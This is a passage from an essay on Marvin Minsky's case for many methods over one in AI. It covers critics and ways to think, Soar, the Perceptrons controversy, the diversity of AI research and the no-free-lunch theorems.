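None of these mechanisms decides which method to use. Minsky (2005), in *Thinking*, proposed that minds contain critics, each of which recognises a certain type of problem or failure. When a critic has enough evidence, it activates a selector, which switches on a way to think. A way to think is a set of mental resources that work together, and a K-line can serve as its selector. Minsky gave five sample rules:

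- When a problem looks familiar, use an analogy with an earlier one.
- When it looks new, find another way to describe it.
- When it is still too hard, split it up.
- When it has too many complications, work on a simpler problem instead.
- When everything else has failed, get help from somebody.

Minsky listed about twenty ways to think, including planning, simulation, logical reasoning, wishful thinking, imagining what someone more capable would do, and giving up. He also counted emotional states as ways to think. Minsky (2008) said in a talk that anger turns off long-range planning and social diplomacy and turns on a few things that make a person act faster, rather than adding something mysterious to rational thought.

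In *Levels of Mental Activities*, Minsky (2005) describes six levels at which critics work. In his example, a woman named Joan uses all six while crossing a street. She hears a sound, sees a car coming, and sprints across because she is afraid of being late. Afterwards she remembers that she has an injured knee. The table combines this story with Minsky's examples of critics at each level.

| Level | What Joan does | What a critic might notice, and the response |
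|---|---|---|
| Inborn reactions | Turns her head at the sound | Something is approaching fast: move away |
| Learned reactions | Recognises the car as a danger | It is noisy here: go somewhere quieter |
| Deliberation | Compares crossing with turning back | An action had bad side effects: undo an earlier choice |
| Reflection | Thinks over her decision to run | Many attempts have failed: choose a better way to think |
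| Self-reflection | Keeps track of her plans and worries about being late | I have been too indecisive: use a method that worked on a similar problem |
| Self-conscious emotions | Wonders what her friends would have thought | My friends might disapprove: feel insecure |

The boundaries between levels are loose. The 2004 version of the design puts inborn and learned reactions in one level and adds a separate level at the top for a person's ideals. In 2008, Minsky conceded that reflection and self-reflection probably don't need separate levels.

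Suppose Joan has promised to take 120 books to Charles's office and owns one large box. She moved her clothes in the same box last month, so the job seems familiar and a selector switches on reasoning by analogy. She fills the box with books but can't lift it.

A deliberative critic recognises this type of failure, in which achieving one goal has made another harder. Minsky suggests trying the goals in the opposite order. Joan therefore starts with the lifting, finds that she can carry 24 books at a time, and packs only that many. This works, but it takes five trips, and she has time for only one.

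Now several critics respond at once. One would have Joan divide the job further, another would have her simplify it, and a third would have her phone a friend. Minsky expected any fixed policy for choosing among them to fail in complicated cases, whether it picked the critic with the highest priority, the strongest response, or the most specific advice. He therefore added higher-level critics that monitor the lower ones. If too many critics respond, a higher-level critic recommends describing the problem in more detail. Joan lists the books and the dates when Charles needs them, and finds that he needs only twenty this week, so one trip is enough.

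The opposite can also happen. If Joan thinks of her problem only as "these books are too heavy for this box", perhaps no critic will recognise it. If none does, a higher critic prompts her to describe it more abstractly. "Moving a heavy load over a distance" may remind her of airports, and then of her suitcase with wheels.

After a success, Joan can store a K-line for the way of thinking that worked and make a new critic to recognise similar problems. On Minsky's view of credit assignment, she should learn to list what is needed before packing, rather than learn something specific to this box or these books.

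Each step in this story is plausible, but the rules omit much of what is needed to carry them out. A critic that responds when a problem looks familiar needs a measure of similarity, and the difficulty of choosing one was Minsky's own objection to single methods. The rule "Describe the problem in more detail" doesn't specify that Joan should ask about dates rather than the colours of the covers. The 2004 design would use large stores of knowledge about where each way to think succeeds and fails, with the causal diversity matrix as one source. A person or a learning process would have to supply that knowledge.

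Under this scheme, a machine can at least stop making the same attempt, because noticing that ten attempts have failed is often much easier than solving the problem.

### Soar, the uniform alternative

Allen Newell thought psychology needed a single theory of all cognition. His book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) offered a candidate called Soar, a program he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar treats every task as a search through a "problem space", which consists of possible situations and the operators that change one situation into another. *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, Suppes's commentary on the book, identified this uniform treatment as a central aspect of Soar.

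Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. At each step, all the rules that match the situation propose or compare operators, and Soar applies the best one. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse and searches another problem space for an answer. When it finds one, it saves the result as a new rule, so the same impasse should not happen again.

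Soar and Minsky's design both change course when they get stuck, but in different ways. Soar recognises only a few general kinds of impasse, such as a tie between operators, and always responds by creating a subgoal and searching. Minsky wanted hundreds of critics for different kinds of trouble, each connected to its own remedy. At the symposium that led to the 2004 design, the AI researcher Ken Forbus described Soar as an effort to eliminate and unify components, and the Minsky and Sloman designs as an effort to accumulate them.

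The two camps also debated in print. In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published eight reviews of Newell's book, including Minsky's *Allen Newell, Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993). Newell had died the year before, so Rosenbloom and Laird wrote the reply. *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994), a collection on competing theories of mind, reprinted the exchange.

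Minsky and Newell disagree partly about where to look for variety. A programmer could write each of Minsky's critics as a Soar rule, and each way to think as a problem space with its own operators. The program would then have many methods and one mechanism for running them. Newell could call this a unified theory, and Minsky could reply that the interesting part was in the rules. But Soar was also built on a stronger claim, that one form of long-term memory and one way of learning are enough. Laird's group later gave up that claim and added separate memories for facts and for past events, a second kind of learning, based on rewards, and a system for mental images. Soar still chooses its operators by the same basic cycle.

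Soar was also criticized as a psychological theory. Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, called Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that it was poorly specified and did not stand up to close empirical testing. This criticism does little to help Minsky's case, because Soar was a running program that people could compare with experiments, and Minsky's theory was far less specific.

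### What people built

Minsky and Sloman presented their designs to about twenty researchers at the April 2002 symposium in St. Thomas, US Virgin Islands. The participants agreed that human-level intelligence would need several kinds of representation and reasoning, but found it harder to agree on what to build. Two of them, Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum, pointed out that nobody had yet specified the components. The group had a diagram showing how different ways to think would fit together, but it still lacked a good list of them.

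Singh proposed a test world in which simulated people would play with blocks, balls and cylinders. The world would be physically simple, but the people would have to cooperate, compete, teach each other and talk about their mistakes. Sloman later suggested measuring progress with a graded series of small scenes. In the first, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a high shelf. In a later one, somebody asks why the person is climbing, and "to get to the top of the ladder" counts as a bad answer, although it is true. Near the end of the series, the person has to build a ladder, notice that the rungs are loose, and refuse to climb it.

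Some participants thought the block world was too simple to be a good test. Others expected even this world to need hundreds of thousands or millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge. Ben Kuipers worried about the rival proposal to start from a practical application, because he expected that someone would find a set of tricks good enough for that application and learn nothing general from it.

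Singh built a small version of the architecture, called EM-ONE, for his doctoral thesis in 2005. It controlled simulated robots in a world like the one he had proposed, where two robots had to work together to build simple things such as a table. Its knowledge was a library of short stories about physical, social and mental events. Some critics used these stories to suggest actions, and others looked for faults in the program's own reasoning.

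In 2008, Minsky described the prototype as small, with the first three levels. Singh had died in 2006, and Minsky said nobody with the same abilities had appeared since. Minsky had been unable to get funding for a larger version. He thought a research group might need five or six years to make a prototype that could do some of what a four-year-old does.

EM-ONE is evidence that a program can run on critics, at least in a very small world. It is weak evidence about Minsky's larger claim, because the difficulties that concerned him appear when there are a great many critics and many respond at once. The lack of a successor doesn't count much against the design either, since few people tried to build one. Singh had noted in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of *The Society of Mind*, partly because its mechanical details are scattered throughout the book.

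Cyc grew much larger. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that people find too obvious to write down, such as that you can pull something with a string but not push it with one. By the time of the symposium, Cyc had more than a million facts and rules. Lenat estimated that an adult's common sense might take 100 million, so after eighteen years the project had about 1% of what he thought it needed.

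The other participants disagreed about how much of the problem Cyc would solve. Jeffrey Siskind doubted it had the spatial knowledge needed to interpret scenes, and Roger Schank argued that statements in logic were unsuitable for making analogies. Minsky thought each fact might need more information attached, including the problems it could help solve, the arguments for and against using it, and ways to adapt it to new situations. He had made the same complaint about logic in general, that a rule is hard to use well without its purpose.

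Cyc's later history gives Minsky some support. The project expresses its knowledge in one logical language, and a single general reasoner can in principle draw conclusions from all of it. In practice this was too slow, and Cyc's makers say they came to rely on many specialised reasoners, each quick at one kind of inference, though they had not set out to build a society of mind. Given enough time, a general reasoner could in principle reach the same conclusions from the same statements, so Cyc is better evidence that using many methods is faster than that it is necessary.

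### Can anyone test the theory?

In 1991, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of *The Society of Mind*, by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar, with a response from Minsky. Dyer accepted enough of the project to suggest other ways neural networks could represent the structures Minsky described. Some more basic objections also apply to the later book.

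One objection to Minsky's theory is that it has almost no mathematics. It doesn't predict how many critics a mind needs, how fast K-lines should form, or when adding another agent does more harm than good. Minsky anticipated such complaints in his early papers on the theory, where he wrote that there are real questions about the overall organisation of a mind, and that a detailed theory misses the point if machines that use it can't think. That is a fair defence of working on the large questions first, but it doesn't help anyone decide between his organisation and a different one.

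When some participants at the symposium asked whether one reflective level would be enough, he similarly answered that current theories explained too little, so researchers should add parts to them now and simplify later. The risk is that a theory with enough parts can explain almost anything.

Minsky used his theory to explain the case of Elliot, a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error*. After surgeons removed a brain tumour and some of his frontal lobes, Elliot still seemed intelligent, but he could spend a whole day deciding how to sort some documents. He also showed no sadness, impatience or frustration. Damasio suggested that the loss of emotion had damaged Elliot's ability to decide. Minsky suggested instead that the surgery had damaged critics, or their connections, and that without them Elliot could neither change his way of thinking nor have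 the large mental changes that people call emotions. Both accounts fit what Damasio observed. To choose between them, researchers would need patients who had lost only their emotions or only their ability to decide, and Minsky's theory doesn't specify where to look for the critics.

As a proposal for building machines, the theory is easier to test, because someone can build one and see whether it works. A working machine would show that the design is sufficient, but a failure wouldn't refute the theory, because the builders could always have chosen the wrong critics.

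The remaining objection is that if a mind needs critics to choose its methods and higher critics to choose among those critics, it seems to need still higher ones, without end. Minsky's best reply, in *The Society of Mind*, is to divide the mind into an A-brain, which deals with the outside world, and a B-brain, which watches the A-brain. The B-brain only has to notice signs of trouble that look the same in any problem, such as repeating the same steps or wandering without progress, so it doesn't have to understand the problem itself. The series of critics can stop if each one has an easier job than those below it.

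This works well for loops, since a program can detect that it has returned to exactly the same state. Lack of progress is harder to judge. Minsky quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who sat at his table for an hour or two every day, tried a great number of combinations and got nowhere. On a later problem in the same research, the answer came to him as he stepped onto a bus. A simple manager monitoring his work at the table would have detected only repeated failure, and could not have determined whether those hours were wasted or were preparing the solution.

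## What did he hold against researchers who back one method?

Minsky thought that a research field, like a person, can get stuck by continuing to use a method after it has stopped helping. He told the science journalist John Horgan in May 1993 that this had happened to AI. In Horgan (2026), *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised 1990s profile, Minsky complains that he can't get AI researchers to see how much the brain relies on organising unreliable methods. Over the years he blamed this on the researchers' taste in theories, their habits and their funding.

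### Physics envy

Minsky used the term "physics envy" for the wish to explain the mind with a few laws, as Isaac Newton had explained mechanics with three. In *Smart Machines*, he accused psychologists of it, and he told Horgan that AI researchers had it too. He also told a story about a psychologist named Hull, who tried to find such laws for memory. As Minsky told it, Hull had about 120 laws by the time he gave up and could no longer keep track of them.

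Minsky thought biology was a better model. In a December 2007 talk, he argued that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest adequate theory, misleads people who study the brain. He repeated his argument from the number of brain parts, this time comparing about 400 brain centres with theories that have six processes. He added that brains use a fifth of the body's energy, and that evolution would not have kept parts that used energy but did nothing. He claimed that if one creature is 2% more efficient than another, none of the less efficient kind will be left after a hundred generations.

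This is too fast. If the more efficient type has 2% more offspring and both types start out equally common, the other type still makes up about 12% of the population after a hundred generations, because $1.02^{100}$ is only about 7. It takes around 350 generations to fall to 0.1%. That is still quick for evolution, so Minsky's point about efficiency holds. But we can't infer the number of principles from the number of centres. Newton didn't need a separate law for each planet, and the same six processes could operate on different material in 400 places.

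Minsky did want AI to copy physics in one respect, by rewarding people who find what is wrong with a theory. He wrote in his 2008 lecture handout that physicists win Nobel Prizes for this, while AI researchers conceal limitations to keep their investors.

### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers called the two sides of this quarrel "neats" and "scruffies", names usually credited to Roger Schank in the 1970s. Neats want a formal theory, often in logic, and like to prove things about it. Scruffies put together whatever seems to work and test it by running it. This quarrel is separate from the one between symbolic AI and neural networks. Someone who proves theorems about networks is a neat, and someone who keeps patching a large set of hand-written rules is a scruffy.

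Minsky's sympathies were mostly with the scruffies. In *Smart Machines* he recalled that combining several methods in one program had seemed "almost immoral" to programmers, who had learned to find one good method and remove every bug from it. Minsky thought this made sense only in a closed world where nothing changes. Programmers joke about "software rot", in which a program runs correctly for years and then starts making mistakes although nobody has changed it. For example, a program that stores years as two digits works until the year 2000.

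But Minsky wanted to keep neat methods. In the 1990 essay, he proposed pairing each neat kind of representation or inference with some "scruffier" machinery to connect the knowledge with the machine's goals. A theorem prover can draw endless valid conclusions from a set of axioms, most of them useless, so it needs rules of thumb for choosing which to pursue.

The neats could reasonably reply that other people can check and extend a formal theory, while a scruffy program often depends on the person who wrote it. Minsky faced this problem when Singh died. In 2007 he complained that AI had grown slowly because nobody could add to anyone else's system or combine two systems. Agreed formalisms are one way to make both possible.

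### The investment principle

Researchers who don't want to imitate Newton may still stay with one method because they are good at it. Minsky explains why in section 14.5 of *The Society of Mind*, *The Investment Principle*. Our oldest ideas have an unfair advantage over later ones because we have had longer to collect ways of using them. A good pianist who takes up the organ will do better at first by playing it like a piano and fixing each fault until none show. Learning a new technique would probably be better for her in the long run, but Minsky wrote that we are almost always in the "short run".

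Suppose a researcher's programs score 80 on a test with a familiar method and still gain 2 points a year. With an unfamiliar method, they start at 50 but gain 10 points a year. The new method would overtake the old one late in the fourth year, after a three-year grant had ended.

Minsky's most extreme example was the genetic code, which has hardly changed in a billion years. He thought it was not very efficient or reliable, but so much now depends on it that changing one detail would kill every cell. He was also hard on himself. He had been a musical prodigy, but told Horgan he stopped playing after deciding that music had become a soporific.

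The principle explains why people might stay with a bad method, but they would stay with a good one for the same reasons. A researcher who refuses to switch may have judged correctly that the alternative is worse. Minsky gave no way to tell these cases apart in advance.

### Eight approaches and their faults

Minsky gave his most complete list of single approaches in a handout for his talk at an MIT workshop on 17 April 2008. The programme, MIT's *Avogadro-Scale Computing* (2008), lists the talk as "How to Build a Brain", but the handout has a different title. The handout lists eight specialties, and the right-hand column below gives the fault he found in each.

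| Approach | How it works | Minsky's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Learns from rewards and penalties | Needs better credit assignment |
| Rule-based systems | Apply if-then rules | Do not scale up well |
| Neural networks | Adjust connection weights to fit examples | Don't support reflective thought |
| Statistical methods | Estimate probabilities from past cases | Don't support good abstractions |
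| Formal logic | Derives conclusions from axioms | Too rigid to exploit analogies |
| Genetic programs | Vary programs at random and keep the best | Can't represent "negative" knowledge |
| Baby machines | Start with little structure and learn the rest | Never developed high cognitive levels |
| Insect-like robots | React directly to their sensors | Never developed high cognitive levels |

He had explained some of these objections four months earlier, in the 2007 talk. Minsky said a large system would need something like a court to settle conflicts between rules, and nobody had got one to work. He said statistical methods, then the dominant approach, do well until something new happens. He objected to genetic programs because natural selection preserves whatever helped an animal's ancestors survive but keeps no record of what killed the others. A child who listens to fairy tales, by contrast,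 learns about thousands of bad things that can happen to people.

Minsky's claim that genetic programs can't represent negative knowledge is about what the method could ever do. His objection that baby machines had never reached high cognitive levels only describes results up to 2008, so it could go out of date. In the same handout, he complains that no program can tell a dog from a cat, but within about six years neural networks could do it from photographs with nearly 99% accuracy.

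Minsky wanted researchers to find out which problems each method suits, and he thought the way AI was funded made this harder. In 2007 he said that governments and philanthropists used to pay for AI but that investors now did, and that nobody advertises a system that doesn't work. If five groups each hide the same limitation, a sixth has to discover it again.

However, government money had caused similar trouble. By 1969, when the US Defense Department was AI's richest patron, sponsors already wanted quick results and the promise of something much bigger to follow. According to Papert's 1988 essay, this encouraged researchers to present a narrow success as the start of a universal method.

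### Papert against universal mechanisms

Papert thought the search for universal mechanisms was part of AI's culture, partly because of money and partly because mathematicians had founded much of the field. He accused both symbolic and connectionist researchers of a "category error", the belief that a mechanism at work in every system explains them all. He compared this to expecting an account of how life began to explain why tigers have stripes. Neurons, or if-then rules, might be involved in both playing chess and falling in love without explaining how the two differ.

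This objection is strong against a theory of psychology but weaker against an engineering project. If one learning procedure can produce both a chess player and a translator, engineers have what they wanted, even if nobody can explain how the two skills differ. Papert also expected that none of the rival approaches would win and that the field would stop looking for universal mechanisms. Most of the field later switched to neural networks.

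Seymour Papert wanted researchers to ask what networks are good for, rather than whether they are good. He wrote that he and Minsky had tried to do this in *Perceptrons* (1969), but the field had read the book as a case for abandoning networks.

### Did Minsky narrow the field himself?

The perceptron was a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it has one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, it answers "yes" when

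$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\theta$ is a threshold. No choice of weights lets this machine tell whether its two inputs are different. It has to answer "no" to two zeros, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It has to answer "yes" when only one input is 1, so each weight must be greater than $\theta$. But then the sum of the weights is also greater than $\theta$, and the machine wrongly answers "yes" to two ones.

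A second layer removes this difficulty, and in the 1980s connectionists trained a small network to do the task, though it needed 2,232 rounds of training. Minsky and Papert had proved much harder results about one-layer machines, for example that they need to be very large to tell whether a figure is in one piece. They had no such proof for networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called it an important problem to find out whether they were right.

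In the popular story, the book stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. Minsky used to tell it that way too. He said in a 1981 profile that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those."

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the damage came before the book appeared, when the three main American groups were already in trouble (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network machine in 1966 and turned to robotics within symbolic AI. Only Rosenblatt, at Cornell, was still working on neural networks, with a machine called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak.

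Rosenblatt could not get the money for his perceptron research. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, had about $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. A former Navy official told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more well before Minsky and Papert's book, Perceptrons, came out. The machines also had technical problems, since nobody had a good way to train several layers. Olazaran calls the book the "last push". But Minsky and Papert had been circulating drafts since about 1965, so their arguments may have had some of their effect before publication.

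In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran asked why so many people believed that *Perceptrons* had proved neural networks hopeless. He attributed this to the rise of symbolic AI, which had gained institutions and money and had to justify its position. In 1976, Newell and the economist Herbert Simon counted the lack of any competing hypothesis as evidence for the symbolic approach, but this was weak evidence because the competitors had lost their funding.

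Olazaran assumes from the start that technical evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he was unlikely to find that it had settled this one. The dates and the interviews don't depend on that assumption.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, criticised Minsky and Papert more harshly. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which appeared in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus* as Papert's essay, they argue that symbolic AI and neural networks had both solved easy problems and got stuck on harder ones. Minsky and Papert made this complaint about perceptrons in 1969, and the mathematician James Lighthill made it about symbolic programs three years later. By 1970, though, symbolic AI had the money, the journals and the graduate programmes, while only a few isolated people still worked on networks.

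Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort going into networks. He pointed out that more than half of it covers what perceptrons can do. In his view, people in the field wanted a single verdict on each mechanism, so they treated a study of one simple machine as a verdict on all networks. That is partly fair, but the remark about sterility encouraged them to read it that way. Minsky and Papert, two of the best-known opponents of one-method research, had helped to leave AI with fewer methods.

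It is hard to say how much time was lost as a result. Yuxi Liu, in *The Perceptron Controversy*, argues that networks failed in the 1960s because nobody could make them larger, and recovered in the 1980s when a new training procedure allowed it. In the discussion of Liu's essay, a computer engineer adds that networks would have needed far more computation than the hardware of the time could provide. Another participant disagrees, citing TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network from the 1990s. Training it took about $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations. A machine built from 1960s magnetic cores, updating 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, could have done this in two or three days, if anyone had known the training procedure.

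Papert agreed about the hardware, writing that the famous networks of the 1980s could easily have run on the computers of 1970. He meant that the excitement about them had little to do with technical progress, but if he was right, people could also have tried these networks much sooner.

A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, and others joined them in the 1980s. They did what Minsky objected to and kept to one approach for decades, while most of their colleagues thought it was a dead end. That approach became the basis of nearly all modern AI, and in 2024 two of them, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, won the Nobel Prize in Physics. If these researchers had followed Minsky's rule, they would have stopped. Their success doesn't make stubbornness a good policy in general, since people who spent their careers on methods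 that failed are much less famous.

### Stubborn people in a varied field

Philosophers of science have worked out how a field can be varied even if nobody in it is. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, distinguished what is best for each scientist to believe from what is best for the community. A small example in the style of his models has ten researchers and two methods. There is a 60% chance that method A can solve the problem and a 30% chance that B can, and at most one of them will work. Each researcher who joins a method halves the chance of missing a solution that is there. If $a$ researchers choose A and $b$ choose B, the chance that somebody succeeds is

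$$0.6\,(1 - 2^{-a}) + 0.3\,(1 - 2^{-b})$$

If all ten researchers choose A because it is more likely to work, the field's chance of success is 60%. If they split evenly, it is 87%. If they care only about credit, which everyone on the winning method shares equally, they will settle with seven on A and three on B, since anyone who moved could expect a smaller share. The field's chance of success is then 86%, close to the best possible, although nobody was trying to help the field.

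Minsky advised students to avoid the most popular field. He told Electronic Design, in *Marvin Minsky*, that only four other researchers were working on neural networks when he began. By 2008, he said, there were many thousands, with an interesting discovery every few years, so each had less than one chance in 1,000 of making an important contribution.

Kevin Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, simulated researchers who learn from one another's results. Each uses whichever of two methods looks better so far, and one is in fact slightly better. If everyone sees all the results at once, a few unlucky experiments can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities do better if results spread slowly or if their members hold their opinions stubbornly, but communities with both traits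 may take too long to agree.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right. The case resembles that of *Perceptrons*. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, with small differences between the methods and little data. In easier cases it is better to share everything.

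These models are a partial answer to Minsky's charge. A field can explore many methods even if each researcher believes in only one, and it may need some researchers to be unreasonable. But Kitcher and Zollman treat methods as rivals and assume that one will turn out best. If a capable machine needs several methods together, eight groups of specialists will produce eight parts, and nobody will be there to combine them. This was closer to Minsky's complaint in 2008. His own list showed that the field had plenty of variety, but he saw too little work on combining the methods. Only some of the field's members need to do that work.

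### How varied is AI research now?

Variety of this kind is possible to measure, at least roughly. Researchers sort papers into topics and work out what share $p_i$ of the papers each topic has, and how different topics $i$ and $j$ are, on a scale $d_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. A common measure, the Rao–Stirling index, is

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

A field split evenly between two completely different topics scores 0.5. A 90–10 split between them scores 0.18, and an even split between two nearly identical topics, with $d_{ij} = 0.1$, scores 0.05.

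In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger and colleagues (2020) analysed the text of AI papers in a large preprint database. They found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years, a weaker finding than the narrowing in their title. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic research and also more influential, judging by citations and collaborations. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and needs a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, ethical and social questions, and uses such as health.

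This fits Minsky's suspicion of investors, but companies may simply have chosen the method that worked best. The study also predates the boom in large language models. And an index of topics would not measure what bothered Minsky most, the failure to combine methods in one machine. A thousand specialists in a thousand methods would score very well on it even if nobody ever combined two of them.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use a stronger term, "epistemic monoculture". They trace the dominance of deep learning to the late 1980s, when the US government began asking AI researchers for measurable progress. The field adopted benchmarks, which are shared tests that score every method. Benchmarks partly address Minsky's complaint about hidden failures, because anyone can see a low score. But they worsen the effect of the investment principle, because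 a new method has to compete on the test while people are still learning how to use it.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, gave the matter its own chapter, "Diversity of AI Research Approaches", in a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers prepared the report, and 475 others answered a survey for it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the report's conclusions to a panel of hundreds, which mixes up the two groups.

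In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human ability across most kinds of task. The survey covered the opinions of one group of researchers at the start of 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. It also does not show what those researchers were working on. A researcher can doubt that a method will be enough and still use it every day because it gives the best results this year.

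## Can mathematics decide between one method and many?

Minsky argued in 1990 that even a learner with almost no built-in structure assumes something about which things are alike. Researchers now call such assumptions inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A few years later, David Wolpert proved theorems that people often cite as showing that no single bias, and so no single method, can be enough. Other mathematical work, begun in the 1960s, describes one formula for prediction that hardly anything can beat. Both sets of results are correct, but neither proves as much about Minsky's claim as it first seems.

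### No free lunch

Suppose every day is either sunny (S) or rainy (R), and a learner that has seen the weather on Monday and Tuesday must predict Wednesday's. There are eight possible sequences: SSS, SSR, SRS, SRR, RSS, RSR, RRS and RRR. The rule "same again" copies Tuesday's weather and is right in SSS, SRR, RSS and RRR. The opposite rule, "change", is right in the other four. Each pair of first days is followed by sun in one sequence and rain in another, so any prediction is right in exactly one of the two. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is therefore right half the time.

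Wolpert's theorems generalise this. Let $f$ be the true relation between questions and answers, $m$ the number of examples the learner has seen, and $\Phi$ its error on the cases it has not seen. For any two learning methods $A$ and $B$, and the usual ways of counting errors,

$$\sum_f E(\Phi \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f E(\Phi \mid f, m, B)$$

In words, if we add up the expected errors over every possible truth, all methods get the same total. The error counts only unseen cases because any method can memorise the ones it has seen. Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem for search in 1997. As an example, Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all possible landscapes, a program that looks for the lowest point by walking downhill does no better than one that walks uphill.

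Choosing between the two weather rules scores no better than using either one alone, so the example does not show that each kind of problem needs its own method. A third rule predicts "same again" if the first two days were alike and "change" if they differed. This is a very small version of Minsky's design, with two methods and a critic that chooses between them. It is right in SSS, SRS, RSR and RRR, which is four out of eight again.

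Wolpert makes the same point about a common selection procedure. In cross-validation, a researcher sets aside some of the data, trains several methods on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the part set aside. In "anti-cross-validation", the researcher keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible truths, the two procedures do equally well. So the theorem applies to a procedure that chooses among many methods just as it applies to a single method.

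Another version of the theorem doesn't average over anything. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes it, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do perfectly. This resembles Minsky's view that every method fails somewhere, but it also applies to a machine with a hundred methods and a selector, because that machine takes in data and gives out predictions and so is a learner in the mathematical sense.

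### Real problems are not drawn evenly

In most places the weather tends to stay the same from one day to the next. Suppose three sunny days (SSS) and three rainy days (RRR) each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences 1/12 each. "Same again" is now right two-thirds of the time and "change" only one-third. In Wolpert's general formula, a method's performance is the sum, over every possible truth, of the probability of that truth times how well the method does on it, so a good method does well on the likely truths.

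Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely landscapes exactly when shuffling the heights in any landscape always gives a landscape that is also in the set. Few sets meet this condition. With three places and two possible heights, 15 of the 255 possible sets do. With ten places and the same two heights, 2,047 sets do, out of about $2 \times 10^{308}$. A collection of real mountain ranges would fail, because moving every square metre of the Alps to a random position doesn't produce a mountain range.

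Wolpert points out that even if some problems are likelier than others, this gives no reason to prefer a method until we can say which ones are likelier. For example, predicting "change" would win if the weather tended to alternate, by the same margin that predicting "no change" wins if the weather tends to persist.

Goldblum and colleagues try to say which ones, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. So someone who draws evenly from all possible datasets will nearly always get noise that nobody could learn from, whereas real datasets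 compress well.

Neural networks seem to have a matching preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and fed them to a small network designed for images, with each column of the table as one pixel. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures were useless or harmful, but it still predicted well. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained networks with random weights produced simple sequences much more often than complicated ones. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

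They illustrate this with a polynomial that has many terms and a penalty for using the higher powers. It does about as well as a short polynomial when there is little data and about as well as a long one when there is plenty, so nobody has to choose between them. This is a fair example of one method replacing two. Their example with neural networks is harder to classify. A small image network did better on small collections of pictures, and a larger one did better on a big collection. They trained both and mixed their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, and the mixture did well in both cases. They call this a single learner, but Minsky could have called it two methods and a mechanism for managing them.

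They also show that choosing among methods automatically can be surprisingly safe. If a program picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples, there is a probability above 99% that the winner's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. This doesn't contradict Wolpert, because the guarantee assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee also holds if the labels are random, but then every model gets about half of them right, so choosing among them gains nothing.

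Wolpert would reply that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world. Goldblum and colleagues can accept this, because they defend the assumption with measurements. Those measurements cover a modest number of datasets, mostly for classification tasks. They are good evidence that very different problems share some structure, but weaker evidence that they share enough for one learner to do everything people do.

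### One formula for prediction

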